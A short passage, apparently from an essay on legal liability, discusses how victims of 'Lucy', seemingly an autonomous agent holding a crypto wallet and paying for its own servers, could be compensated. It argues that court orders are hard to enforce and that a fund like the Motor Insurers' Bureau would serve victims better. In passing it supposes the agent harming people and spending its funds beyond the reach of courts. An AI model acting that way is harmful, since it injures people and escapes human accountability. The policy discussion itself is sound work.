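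A court might claim authority over Lucy's wallet in the same way, but it could collect the money only if somebody obtained the key or Lucy moved the money through an exchange that obeys court orders. By then Lucy might have spent it all on server rent. A fund like the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays when there is nobody to pursue, would be a much better source of compensation for Lucy's victims than the wallet.
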